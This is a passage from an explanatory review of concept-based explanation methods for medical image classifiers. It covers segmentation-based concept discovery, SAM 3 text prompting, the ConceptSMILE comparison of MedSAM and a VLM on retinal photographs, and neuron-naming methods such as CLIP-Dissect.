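For photographs of basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. ACE's main advantage over a fixed vocabulary is that it can find a concept like this without anyone suspecting it beforehand. In the invented retinopathy classifier that relies on a dark camera border, a VLM choosing from a list of lesions could never report the border, but ACE could if the border formed its own segments.

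People also found the groups coherent. Thirty participants correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts. Removing the five most important concepts from each photograph caused the classifier to misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. This is evidence that the classifier depends on those concepts, although the altered photographs were also unlike anything in the training data.

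### The padding problem

The same difficulty affects the embedding step. A classifier trained on complete photographs receives a single patch, stretched and surrounded by grey. Its activations reflect the patch, the grey and the outline between them. Ghorbani and colleagues used a grey value of 117.5, which Inception-V3 converts to zero, but a zero input isn't necessarily neutral for a network whose training images had no large flat areas of it. A neutral colour is hard to find for chest X-rays, since black looks like air and white looks like bone.

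Enlargement causes a separate problem in medicine. Microaneurysms and small haemorrhages are both dark red spots on the retina, and doctors tell them apart partly by size. Enlarging both to fill the classifier's input removes the size difference, so ACE could group them together even if the classifier separates them well in whole photographs.

An alternative is inpainting, in which a program fills the hidden area with a guess based on the rest of the image. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, a 2025 conference paper by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, points out that this can restore the information that was meant to be hidden, and that the better generative models take a lot of compute to train. The paper's method, HU-MCD, keeps each segment at its original size and position and hides the rest of the image inside the network.

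HU-MCD first uses SAM to segment 400 images per class. It then passes each image through the classifier together with a mask. Each activation in a convolutional network depends on a small neighbourhood in the previous layer, so HU-MCD can drop activations that depend only on hidden pixels and keep the others. Edges are harder to handle because neighbourhoods there contain both visible and hidden pixels. An earlier version of the technique filled the edge with averages of nearby visible pixels, but SAM's masks fit so tightly that this could erase an object's shape. HU-MCD instead applies the mask after the first layer has processed the whole image, which reveals a narrow band of context around the segment. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD first shrinks the mask so that a background region does not reveal the outline of the object in front of it.

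A clustering algorithm then groups the segments by their activations. Each group becomes a concept with several directions in activation space, where TCAV would use a single direction. The program splits an image's activations φ into a part for each concept and a remainder that no concept covers. Because the head is linear, the class score splits in the same way:

score = w·φ₁ + w·φ₂ + … + w·φₖ + w·φ(remainder) + b

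Here w holds the head's weights for the class and b is its constant. The size of the remainder measures how much of the score the discovered concepts leave unexplained, and ACE does not report this measure. The split works only at a layer where all later steps are linear.

To test whether people could understand the concepts, Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 participants an image with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts it belonged to. They chose correctly 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, an earlier method that decomposes the activations of whole images. Participants also found 67% of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 46% of ACE's. HU-MCD's importance scores were also better than ACE's at predicting which regions would change the classifier's output when the researchers hid or revealed them.

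HU-MCD differs from ACE in its segments, its clustering and its masking, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from avoiding padding. The test also used ten classes of everyday objects. HU-MCD ignores masks that cover less than 1% of the image, which would cause trouble in medicine. It would ignore the 2,000-pixel exudate in the example above, which is a fifth of the minimum size.

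Other SAM-based methods avoid clustering. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) describes one, Explain Any Concept, which uses SAM to divide a single image into concepts and fits a small stand-in model that imitates the classifier on that image. Estimating each segment's effect takes little computation with the stand-in, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the stand-in imitates the classifier. The survey also reports the developers' warning that someone could misuse the method to explain medical predictions with unrelated concepts, such as cats or trains.

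### Which segments carry information about the classifier

MedSAM, ACE and HU-MCD all outline regions of an image, but MedSAM's outlines, like a VLM's labels, contain no information about the diagnostic classifier. ACE and HU-MCD's results would change with the classifier, because a different classifier would map the segments to different points in its activation space and weight them differently in its classification head.

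Information about the classifier enters through the clustering and scoring steps. The segmentation step does not use the classifier, so these methods will miss anything the classifier relies on that no segment isolates. A cluster of similar activations is evidence only that the classifier encodes a concept, so any evidence that its predictions depend on the concept has to come from the scoring.

A classifier may also group segments differently from people. ACE occasionally returned groups that looked incoherent, and Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that segments the network treats as similar may not look similar to humans. Such a group could faithfully reflect how the classifier works. Choosing methods by how well participants recognise the concepts therefore rewards plausibility and could favour a method that discards concepts people don't understand.

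*LCE* (2024) found that even a version of SAM trained on medical images did not produce meaningful concepts from ultrasound on its own. Its method for explaining ultrasound classifiers therefore also uses the classifier to guide segmentation. It runs two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and LIME, on the classifier and prompts the segmentation model with the regions they mark. The resulting masks depend on the classifier, but any errors in the heatmaps carry over into them.

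### Naming, and properties without an outline

Someone has to name the groups of segments, because a doctor cannot do much with a label like "concept 14". In the ACE study, participants described each group in one word, and on average 56% of them chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The segments showed everyday objects, but the same ambiguity in a retinal image could determine whether an explanation uses the word "exudate" or "drusen".

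When the images are medical, an expert has to name the groups. *Concept-based reasoning in medical imaging* (Vats, Pedersen and Mohammed, 2023) used an image generator instead of segmentation, but its concepts also needed names. It obtained 512 candidates for images from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a tiny camera. A gastroenterologist with 28 years of experience looked through the images and identified mild and severe inflammation, changes in blood vessels, ulcers and polyps. The researchers set aside other candidates, such as debris, intestinal fluid and the type of capsule, because they were irrelevant to disease. But a classifier that relies on an irrelevant feature is using a shortcut, so this kind of selection can remove the most important part of an explanation.

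Some properties have no useful outline. Breast density, for example, is the proportion of dense tissue in the whole breast. A mask of the breast gives its shape but not its density, and a small segment shows only local texture. A program could outline the dense tissue and compute its share, but that tissue often fades into fat without a clear edge. A lesion's overall colour presents the same problem, as does its asymmetry, which is a relation between its two halves. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE covers only concepts that exist as groups of pixels. A VLM can score an image against the phrase "dense breast tissue", though the score may be inaccurate.

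Even lesions can lack a definite edge. Many shade gradually from areas where doctors are confident into areas where they are not, as Xu, Udupa and colleagues (2026) note in *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images*. Computing a Dice score against one expert's outline treats that outline as exact.

### Segmenting from a phrase

The newest segmentation models accept words, which combines the language and segmentation routes to concepts. *SAM 3* (2025), from Meta, introduced a model that takes a short noun phrase, an example region or both, and returns a mask for every matching object in the image. Given "exudate", such a model would ideally provide the name, location and area of each exudate without anyone drawing a box.

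The original SAM 3 mostly fails on medical images when prompted only with words. Xu and colleagues tested it with the word "lesion", with a box around one example lesion, and with both. They also tested it with a tight box around every lesion, which is how people use MedSAM. The table gives Dice scores in percent.

| Target | Word only | Example only | Word and example | Box around every lesion |
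|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain metastases (MRI) | 0.7 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 87.9 |
| Stroke (MRI) | 42.5 | 68.4 | 64.9 | 85.7 |
| Lung tumour (CT) | 62.4 | 83.9 | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| Liver tumour (CT) | 24.0 | 75.9 | 77.5 | 86.0 |
| Pancreatic tumour (CT) | 4.0 | 82.3 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| Kidney tumour (CT) | 8.7 | 79.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |

The columns with examples look much better, but the example came from the same scan slice that SAM 3 had to segment. If the slice contained only one lesion, the example already gave its location. The word-only column is therefore the fairest measure of whether SAM 3 can find a named concept, although "lesion" is a vague word.

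More specific words don't solve the problem. In *MedSAM3* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), SAM 3 scored zero when prompted with "breast tumor" and "polyp". When prompted with "liver" in CT scans, it often outlined the lungs. In tissue slides, it scored zero for "nuclei" but 0.68 for "cell". *OPTED* (2026) found something similar in eyelid photographs for research on trachoma, an eye infection. The term "conjunctiva" produced no masks, while "inner surface of eyelid with red tissue" worked in all but 13 of 2,832 images. The phrase that produces a good mask may therefore differ from the name a doctor would give the region.

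SAM 3 can respond to a concept and still produce no mask for it. The model computes a separate score for whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image, and Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) found in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* that a low score can block every detection even when another part of the model responds to the concept. They studied general images, so their finding may not explain the zeros in medicine. Either way, an explanation that lists only the concepts with masks could leave out an exudate because the segmentation model failed to segment it.

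Further training on medical images improves segmentation, but the size of the gain varies widely. The table shows Dice scores from Liu and colleagues for SAM 3 and MedSAM-3, their adapted version. The box prompts came from the expert masks.

| Target | SAM 3, words only | MedSAM-3, words only | MedSAM-3, words and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Breast tumour (ultrasound) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
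| Polyp (endoscopy) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Optic cup (retina) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

*Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) had more success. Averaged over 15 ultrasound datasets, training raised the word-only score from 0.14 to 0.68, and the trained model found 81% of the targets. It still scored about 0.2 lower than the same model given boxes, mainly because it missed targets rather than because it traced them poorly.

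The difference may arise from which parts of SAM 3 the developers retrained. Liu and colleagues left its image and text encoders unchanged and trained only the detector. When Xu and colleagues did the same for brain metastases, using a word and an example as the prompt, the score fell from 77.3 to 76.4%. Adding small trainable modules to the image encoder raised it to 83.0%. *Medical SAM3* (2026) concluded that better prompts alone would not be enough and retrained the full model on 33 datasets from ten types of imaging.

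A mask generated from a phrase still comes entirely from the segmentation model, not the classifier. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) connects such masks to a diagnosis by training a new classifier on segments that CLIP, an object detector and SAM have selected by concept. This explains the new classifier, not one already in use. For an existing retinopathy classifier, a mask labelled "exudate" is useful mainly because it specifies a set of pixels. Researchers can pass those pixels through the classifier's encoder, or remove them from the photograph and see whether the score changes.

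## Semantic and visual concepts compared on the same retinal images

A mask and a label can describe the same exudate, but one may be more reliable than the other. In July 2026, Mollapour and colleagues compared the two on the same retinal photographs, using a set of tests called ConceptSMILE. The masks came from MedSAM, which outlines a target inside a box, and the labels from Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose VLM that answers written questions about an image. The researchers blacked out parts of each photograph and measured how much each model's concept outputs changed. The experiment did not include a retinopathy classifier, so the results concern how the two models produce concepts, not why a classifier makes a diagnosis.

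### How ConceptSMILE works

The test set had 40 fundus photographs, ten from each of four public datasets: HRF, APTOS 2019, ODIR5K and IDRiD. The study tested both models on three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. MedSAM returned masks with response scores. The VLM received the same prompt every time and responded on all three concepts in a fixed format.

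A program divided each photograph into about seven regions of similar colour, known as superpixels. It then made 50 copies of the photograph, each with a different combination of regions painted black. Seven regions allow 128 combinations, so the copies covered about two fifths of them. For each concept, the program computed the response shift:

Δy = y(original) − y(masked copy)

If the VLM's response for vessels is 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on a copy, the shift is 0.3.

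Copies that still resemble the original count for more. An image encoder, DINOv2, converts the original and the copy to lists of numbers, and the distance d between the lists determines the copy's weight:

w = exp(−d²/σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. With σ = 0.5, a copy at distance 0.2 gets a weight of 0.85, and one at distance 1 gets 0.02. Mollapour and colleagues tried two measures of distance. Cosine distance depends on the angle between the lists, while Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one list would have to move to match the distribution of values in the other.

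In the last step, a surrogate model is trained to predict the response shift from the list of blacked-out regions. The surrogate is XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. If the "optic disc" response drops whenever the third region is black, XGBoost gives that region a high importance. The important regions form the explanation. The heatmap method LIME works in much the same way, but usually tracks a classifier's score.

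### How predictable the outputs are

The researchers call the surrogate's accuracy "fidelity" and measure it with R², the share of the variation in response shifts that the surrogate predicts. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average shift. With Wasserstein distance, R² was 0.85 for MedSAM and 0.51 for the VLM. With cosine distance, it was 0.65 for MedSAM and still 0.51 for the VLM. Much of MedSAM's lead therefore depends on how the copies are weighted. Linear surrogates did worse for both models, with 0.53 to 0.65 for MedSAM and 0.33 to 0.38 for the VLM.

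It is also unclear how much of this accuracy would carry over to new copies. XGBoost can come close to memorising 50 examples, and the paper mentions separate test data only for an extra check on a single HRF photograph. In that check, the researchers varied the contrast and covered up to 3% of the retina's width to imitate a blink. R² stayed mostly positive for the vessel and lesion surrogates but sometimes fell below zero for the optic disc surrogate.

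A high R² means that the surrogate can predict the model's response, but checking whether that response depends on the right part of the photograph requires a separate test.

### Whether the important regions contain the concept

Mollapour and colleagues compared each region's importance with a reference label that marks whether the region is relevant to the concept. The AUROC measures how well importance ranks the relevant regions above the others, and 0.5 is chance level. The table gives the results with cosine weighting.

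| Dataset | MedSAM lesion | MedSAM vessels | MedSAM disc | VLM lesion | VLM vessels | VLM disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRF | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.79 | see below | see below | see below |
| APTOS | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.53 | see below | see below | see below |
| ODIR5K | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| IDRiD | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The researchers conclude that MedSAM is more strongly linked to location for well-defined structures. For vessels, its AUROC is above 0.5 in all four datasets with either weighting. The evidence for the optic disc is less clear, because Wasserstein weighting lowers the AUROC to 0.41 in APTOS and 0.21 in IDRiD. For lesions, MedSAM's AUROC is below 0.5 in every dataset with either weighting, so regions without the relevant lesions tended to get higher importance than regions with them. In HRF, the Wasserstein version has an R² of 0.89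 for lesions but an AUROC of 0.18, which means the surrogate predicted MedSAM's lesion response very well but relied mostly on regions without the relevant lesions.

The VLM's results for HRF and APTOS appear to contain a copying error. Accuracy and F1 in the attribution table should have nothing to do with R² and weighted R² in the fidelity table, but the same numbers occur in both. These are the values for the optic disc:

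| Attribution table | Accuracy, F1 | Fidelity table | R², weighted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRF, cosine | 0.7362, 0.7343 | APTOS, cosine | 0.7362, 0.7343 |
| APTOS, cosine | 0.6316, 0.6562 | APTOS, Wasserstein | 0.6316, 0.6562 |
| APTOS, Wasserstein | 0.7383, 0.7313 | ODIR5K, cosine | 0.7383, 0.7313 |
| HRF, Wasserstein | 0.7181, 0.7073 | ODIR5K, Wasserstein | 0.7189, 0.7073 |

Lesions and vessels follow the same pattern. Across the three concepts, 22 of the 24 accuracy and F1 values for HRF and APTOS match an R² value to four decimal places. The two exceptions are the 0.7181 above and an accuracy of 0.0515 for vessels, where the fidelity table has 0.5146. The second mismatch looks like a misplaced decimal point, since 0.05146 rounds to 0.0515 and the weighted R² next to it is only 0.0478.

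The AUROC values in the affected rows don't match the fidelity table, but they range from 0.03 to 0.66 and are hard to trust given the other values in those rows. In the remaining datasets, ODIR5K and IDRiD, the VLM's AUROC is between 0.48 and 0.56 for every concept and both weightings. This suggests that the regions that influenced the VLM's responses were hardly more likely than chance to contain the concept.

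Even the intact results depend on reference labels whose origin the paper doesn't explain, and it lists clinician-validated annotations as future work. It also doesn't explain where MedSAM's boxes came from. If the program drew a box around the optic disc once and reused it for all 50 copies, MedSAM was given the disc's location, while the VLM had to find it.

MedSAM's good vessel results are also surprising because Ma and colleagues name branching vessels as a weakness of the model, and a later review, *Research on Medical Image Segmentation Based on SAM and Its Future Prospects*, reports the same weakness. ConceptSMILE doesn't measure mask accuracy, so a poor vessel mask could still respond to the right regions. The test is also easier when regions are large.

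### Whether concepts respond to their own evidence

A model that has really found the optic disc should change its response more when the disc is blacked out than when some other part of the retina is. ConceptSMILE's faithfulness score is meant to capture this:

faithfulness = r(s, |Δy|)

Here r is the Pearson correlation across the copies of a photograph, s is how strongly each masking affects the concept's own regions, and |Δy| is the size of the response shift. A score of 1 means s and |Δy| rise together in a straight line. The table again uses cosine weighting, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

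| Dataset | MedSAM lesion | MedSAM vessels | MedSAM disc | VLM lesion | VLM vessels | VLM disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRF | 0.62* | 0.50 | 0.39* | 0.45 | 0.60* | 0.22 |
| APTOS | 0.54* | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.58* | 0.38 |
| ODIR5K | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.59* | 0.17 |
| IDRiD | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.71* | 0.32 |

The VLM did better on vessels in all four datasets, and MedSAM did better on lesions and the optic disc. Only the VLM's vessel results are significant in all four datasets. Its correlations for lesions and the optic disc are mostly weak, and none is significant. This is evidence against ranking masks as more faithful than words overall.

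The size of these differences is uncertain. Each row is based on ten photographs, and the paper doesn't explain how it combined their p-values. MedSAM's correlation for the optic disc in APTOS is 0.41, which would have a p-value of about 0.003 with 50 copies of one photograph, but the reported p-value is 0.086. The standard deviation of that correlation is exactly zero, as it is for the disc in ODIR5K and IDRiD. Ten photographs would hardly ever produce identical correlations, so perhaps only one contributed. The paper also doesn't mention correcting for testing 24 correlations. Dividing the usual 0.05 by 24 gives a threshold of about 0.002, which only three of the seven significant results meet: MedSAM's for lesions in APTOS and the VLM's for vessels in ODIR5K and IDRiD.

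MedSAM's lesion results have the highest faithfulness in three datasets but an AUROC below chance in all four. Both can be true because a response can score well on faithfulness while depending more heavily on something other than lesions. In an invented example, lesions are spread evenly over five of the seven regions. Blacking out any of these lowers the lesion response by 1 unit, while blacking out either of the two lesion-free regions lowers it by 2. If each region is black in half of the copies, independently of the others, the correlation between the lesion area removed and the response shift is 5/√65, or 0.62, the same as MedSAM's score in HRF. But the AUROC would be 0, because both lesion-free regions affect the response more than any region with a lesion.

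The same reasoning weakens the VLM's best result. Vessels run across most of the retina, so the vessel area removed by masking is roughly proportional to the total area blacked out. A VLM that became less confident as the photograph became more damaged would therefore score well on vessels and worse on the optic disc, which occupies only one or two regions. The table shows this pattern, but a VLM that recognises vessels would also produce it. Blacking out equal areas, some with many vessels and some with few, would help distinguish the two explanations.

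The surrogate's poor fit adds to the doubt. In ODIR5K, a correlation of 0.59 means that a straight line based on s could explain about 35% of the variation in the size of the VLM's vessel shifts. XGBoost, which was given the blacked-out regions as input, reached an R² of 0.06. In IDRiD, the corresponding figures are 51% and 0.20. The correlation ignores the direction of a shift, which could explain part of the difference if masking often raised the vessel response. XGBoost may also have overfitted.

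### Large regions and black paint

Many of these problems start with the masking. Each of the seven regions covers about 14% of the photograph on average, thousands of times the area of a microaneurysm. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) illustrates ordinary LIME with an image divided into 84 regions. Using only seven keeps the number of combinations small, but masking a small lesion also removes everything else in its region. Masking the optic disc likewise removes large vessels, because the main vessels enter and leave the eye there. If the vessel response falls after the disc region turns black, the cause could be the missing vessels, the missing disc or the black patch.

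Black patches can themselves change a classifier's output. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that masking a small part of an image could make convolutional networks output the wrong class, regardless of which part was masked. The networks seemed to base their output on the pattern of masking instead of what remained visible, and LIME's explanations could become indistinguishable from random ones. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical example in which masking unimportant regions pushed predictions towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible.

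Those studies concern classifiers, but a VLM could react the same way, since a camera wouldn't produce a retinal photograph with large black holes. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that their masking can create artificial patterns and suggest filling the gaps with realistic retina or altering individual lesions instead.

Masking with black is a particular problem for retinal images because fundus photographs usually have a black surround. In the earlier invented example, a classifier diagnosed retinopathy from a dark border that one camera leaves around the picture. Painting that border black would not remove it, and painting part of the retina black might raise the score by making the border look larger. A ConceptSMILE-style test could therefore miss the classifier's reliance on the border.

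### Stable explanations from models that ignore the image

ConceptSMILE also tests whether explanations survive a change that has no medical meaning. The researchers added either a date or an NHS logo to each photograph and ran the whole procedure again. They compared the set A of important regions in the original with the set B in the altered version, using the Jaccard index:

J = (regions in both A and B) / (regions in A or B)

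An index of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they share nothing. The table shows the lowest and highest results across the four datasets.

| Concept | MedSAM, date | VLM, date | MedSAM, logo | VLM, logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.43–0.60 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.25–0.51 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Vessels | 0.66–0.72 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.25–0.43 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Optic disc | 0.96–0.98 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.45–0.99 | 0.43–0.67 |

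MedSAM is more stable on the optic disc, while the VLM is more stable on lesions and usually on vessels. These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of regions in each set. If each set held five of seven regions, any two sets would share at least three, and the lowest possible index would be 3/7, or 0.43. Eleven of the 48 results are exactly 0.43. Two are 0.25, so not every set can have held five of seven, but some of the middling values may be no better than chance.

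High stability can also mean that a model is ignoring the image. If a model gives the same response whatever the photograph shows, every region has an importance of zero. A program that breaks ties in a fixed order will then pick the same "important" regions each time, giving a Jaccard index of 1. The VLM's lesion explanations were almost perfectly stable when a date was added, but its lesion response was only weakly related to masking the lesions. We would expect both results from a model that makes little use of the lesions, but they don't prove that this is the cause. The paper's consistency test, which repeats the procedure on an unchanged photograph, is ambiguous for the same reason. The importance scores had a standard deviation below 0.02 for both models, but scores from a model with a constant response would vary even less.

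Some medical VLMs ignore the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer et al., 2026) tested this by swapping each patient's X-ray for another patient's while keeping the question the same. One swap used a patient with the same status for the finding (present or absent), and the other used a patient with the opposite status. A model that uses the image should change its correct answers much more often after the second swap.

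Qwen3-VL-32B, from a newer generation of the VLM used in ConceptSMILE, changed 48.4% of its correct answers after an opposite-status swap and 25.7% after a same-status swap. Mistral-Small-4 changed 15.0% and 13.6%, so its answers varied but did not track the finding. LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM, answered yes to every question, so it changed none of its correct answers and would rank best of the three on a test of stability alone.

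Vessels and the optic disc are especially prone to this problem because nearly every fundus photograph shows them, so a VLM can correctly report both without using the image. Lotfinia and colleagues used a similar set of 452 questions in which the finding was always present. A language model that received no X-rays answered 91.8% of them correctly, though it would have scored at chance on a balanced set.

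Low sensitivity to wording does not show that a model relies on the image, either. *PSF-Med* (2026) measured how often medical VLMs change their answers when a question is rephrased. MedGemma-27B rarely changed its answers, but 84 to 89% of them matched those it gave without visual information, so it may have been relying partly on the text.

Removing the image is a useful check, but the result depends on how a model answers without one. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. For the three VLMs that normally used the image, every answer they then gave to a question about a finding was "no". If Qwen2.5-VL does the same, its vessel response in ConceptSMILE may fall partly because it shifts towards "no" as the retinal photograph becomes less recognisable.

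Swapping patients' images avoids this problem because both images are real. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares answers on the real image with answers on a blank image, scrambled pixels, no image and a deceptively similar image. ConceptSMILE has none of these controls, but a researcher could easily add a swap by replacing a photograph that shows exudates with one that doesn't.

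### What the comparison can say about masks and words

Even with better controls, this experiment would compare two particular models more than two kinds of concept. MedSAM is a medical model, while Qwen2.5-VL is a general one whose size the paper doesn't state. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL answered 51.4% of questions correctly in *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models for Ophthalmic Visual Question Answering with OphthalWeChat* (2025), slightly behind two commercial models. A stronger or medically trained VLM might reverse some of the results. Mollapour and colleagues tried to include Gemini, but their many altered photographs appeared to trigger Google's usage restrictions.

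MedSAM-3 would allow a fairer comparison. Liu and colleagues kept box prompts when they added phrases, so one model could outline the same exudate from a box and from the word "exudate". Any difference would come from the prompt instead of the training data.

A bigger obstacle is that "faithfulness" in ConceptSMILE means only that a model's concept output responds to the concept's own evidence. MedSAM's "lesion" output and the VLM's "vessels" output can each be faithful to the model that produced them, but there is no diagnosis to explain. Mollapour and colleagues state that they don't treat the two models as diagnostic classifiers and that their results are not causal proof.

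The framework could include a classifier, since its formulas work for any numerical output. Researchers would run the 50 copies of each photograph through a retinopathy classifier and record its score alongside the concept responses. Suppose blacking out the exudates lowers the VLM's "exudate" response from 0.9 to 0.1 but the retinopathy score only from 3.2 to 3.0. The VLM's label would then be faithful in ConceptSMILE's sense but almost irrelevant to the diagnosis. A large fall in both would be harder to interpret, because the black patch also removes everything else in the region.

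### Segments and phrases in image classifiers

In *DCBM*, Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2024) built concept bottleneck models, which compute the class from concept scores. They took their concepts from image segments and compared the models with earlier ones whose concepts came from GPT-3. They used everyday images, such as birds and street scenes.

DCBM gets its concepts from up to 50 training images per class. A segmentation or detection model finds regions in these images, and the program crops them and runs the crops through CLIP's image encoder. A clustering algorithm then sorts the resulting encodings into 2,048 groups, and the average of each group becomes a concept. A new image's score for a concept depends on how similar its CLIP encoding is to that average. A linear layer predicts the image's class from these scores. Finally, the program names each concept with the nearest word from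 a list of common English words.

The table shows accuracy in percent. All the methods use the same version of CLIP, so this comparison is more even than the one between MedSAM and Qwen2.5-VL. Some of the figures come from earlier papers. The ranges cover three ways of finding regions.

| Method | Source of concepts | Birds (CUB) | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | Language model | 80.1 | – | 49.4 | 83.9 |
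| LaBo | Language model | – | 84.0 | – | 86.0 |
| DCBM | Image regions | 81.3–82.4 | 77.4–77.9 | 52.1–52.2 | 85.3–85.6 |
| Linear classifier | No concepts | 85.7 | 83.9 | 55.4 | 87.5 |

Concepts taken from image regions work slightly better than language-derived concepts for telling bird species apart, but clearly worse on ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes. However, DN-CBM, another method that learns its concepts from images and names them afterwards, reached 83.6% on ImageNet, so the use of visual concepts doesn't by itself explain DCBM's lower result. The bird result is more relevant to medicine, where diagnoses often depend on small differences, but there is no good reason to expect a gap of one or two points to carry over to retinal disease.

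These figures measure how well concepts support a prediction, not whether they correctly describe the image. In one of DCBM's own examples, it classified a picture of an ambulance correctly, but the concepts it relied on most included a stethoscope, which was not in the picture. DCBM compares the whole of a new image with its stored concepts instead of segmenting it, and CLIP represents ambulances and stethoscopes as similar. A concept cut out of one image can therefore appear in the explanation of another image that doesn't contain it, as can a concept defined by a phrase.

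Prasse and colleagues also tested whether a concept could be located. They placed each test image in a two-by-two grid with three others and used heatmaps to see where its five most important concepts appeared. For scenes, 65% of the heatmap's total fell on the correct image, compared with 25% by chance. For birds, only 34% did, partly because different species share features such as beaks. The concepts' names are even less reliable. One concept behind a correct "hockey" classification was called "thirds", perhaps because a match has three periods. The researchers advise giving the picture of a concept more weight than its name.

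A medical system can also combine regions with the rest of the image, which makes its explanations harder to interpret. *Enhancing Skin Disease Diagnosis* prompts a version of SAM with "lesion" and the names of body parts to segment regions, then trains a classifier on them. Segmentation was unreliable for diseases with unclear borders, such as mycetoma, a chronic infection under the skin, so the classifier also receives features of the whole photograph. The system presents the region that contributes most as the reason for the diagnosis. But the classifier adds the whole-image features to each region's representation before scoring it, so part of that region's contribution may come from elsewhere in the photograph.

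## Attaching words to a trained classifier's internal features

The VLMs and segmentation models described so far produce the same concepts whichever classifier a hospital uses, so a description of the classifier itself has to start from its activations. But a network trained only on images and diagnoses has no text encoder to connect its activations to words. Researchers therefore take words from a VLM or from annotated images and attach them to single neurons, to the whole list of activations, or to directions in activation space.

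### Naming single neurons

A neuron here is one entry in a layer's list of activations. If the layer produces a grid, the neuron's activation is an average over all positions. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, introduced a way to name every neuron in a network without annotated images. It needs the network, a set of sample images and a list of phrases, and works in three steps:

1. CLIP scores every sample image against every phrase, which gives a table with a row for each image and a column for each phrase.
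2. The network processes the same images, and a program records how strongly the neuron responds to each one.
3. The program compares these responses with each column of the table and names the neuron after the phrase that matches best.

The measure of a good match makes a large difference. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the final layer of a ResNet-50, where the correct names are known because each neuron stands for one class. Cosine similarity chose the right name for only 15.9% of the neurons, perhaps because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate them. A measure called soft weighted pointwise mutual information chose the right name for 95%. In simplified form, it is

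score = log p(phrase | top images) − λ log p(phrase)

The first probability is CLIP's estimate that the phrase fits all the images that activate the neuron most. The second averages that estimate over every neuron in the layer, and λ sets how much this average counts. The full version uses the 100 most activating images and gives the highest-ranked ones slightly more weight.

Suppose three retinal photographs activate a neuron most, and CLIP gives "retina" a share of 0.5 and "exudate" a share of 0.4 for each. Multiplying the shares across the three photographs gives 0.5³ = 0.125 for "retina" and 0.4³ = 0.064 for "exudate", so "retina" fits better. But "retina" fits every other neuron's photographs equally well, so its average across neurons is also 0.125, while the average for "exudate" is 0.001. With λ = 1, "retina" scores log(0.125/0.125) = 0 and "exudate" scores log(0.064/0.001), or about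 4.2, so the neuron gets the name "exudate".

The 95% comes from an easy case, since the list of phrases contained the exact class names. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, Oikarinen and Weng judged the descriptions a good match 65.5% of the time. CLIP-Dissect picks the best available phrase even for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, and it can only use concepts that CLIP recognises. It can also choose a phrase for something absent from the sample images. With sample images that included no dogs, it still gave the correct breed to 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons. A doctor therefore cannot always check a name by looking at the sample images.

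A neuron's name is only weakly related to how the final layer uses it. Oikarinen and Weng compared the names of neurons in the second-to-last layer with the names of the classes they feed into. Larger weights tended to connect neurons and classes with more similar names, but the correlation across all 2 million weights was only 0.12.

A neuron can also get its name from something that merely accompanies the feature it detects. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, give the example of a neuron that responds to cartons but gets the name "cat", because cats often appear in cartons. Their method pairs each strongly activating image with a similar image that activates the neuron less than average, such as a cat without a carton. If u and v are CLIP's encodings of the two images, each scaled to length 1, the program replaces u with

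u − γ(u · v)v

where γ is between 0 and 1. This removes some or all of what the images have in common, so the result should be closer to "carton". It can also remove part of the right concept if "carton" and "cat" overlap in CLIP's space. Bouanani and colleagues report better names for networks trained on everyday images and for one that classifies skin lesions.

### Neurons for implants and calcifications

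Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP-Dissect to breast imaging in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*. They replaced CLIP with Mammo-CLIP, a VLM trained on mammograms and radiology reports. They worked with two radiologists to compile 763 phrases, of which 369 concern mammography and 394 are ordinary words for materials, objects, colours and the natural world.

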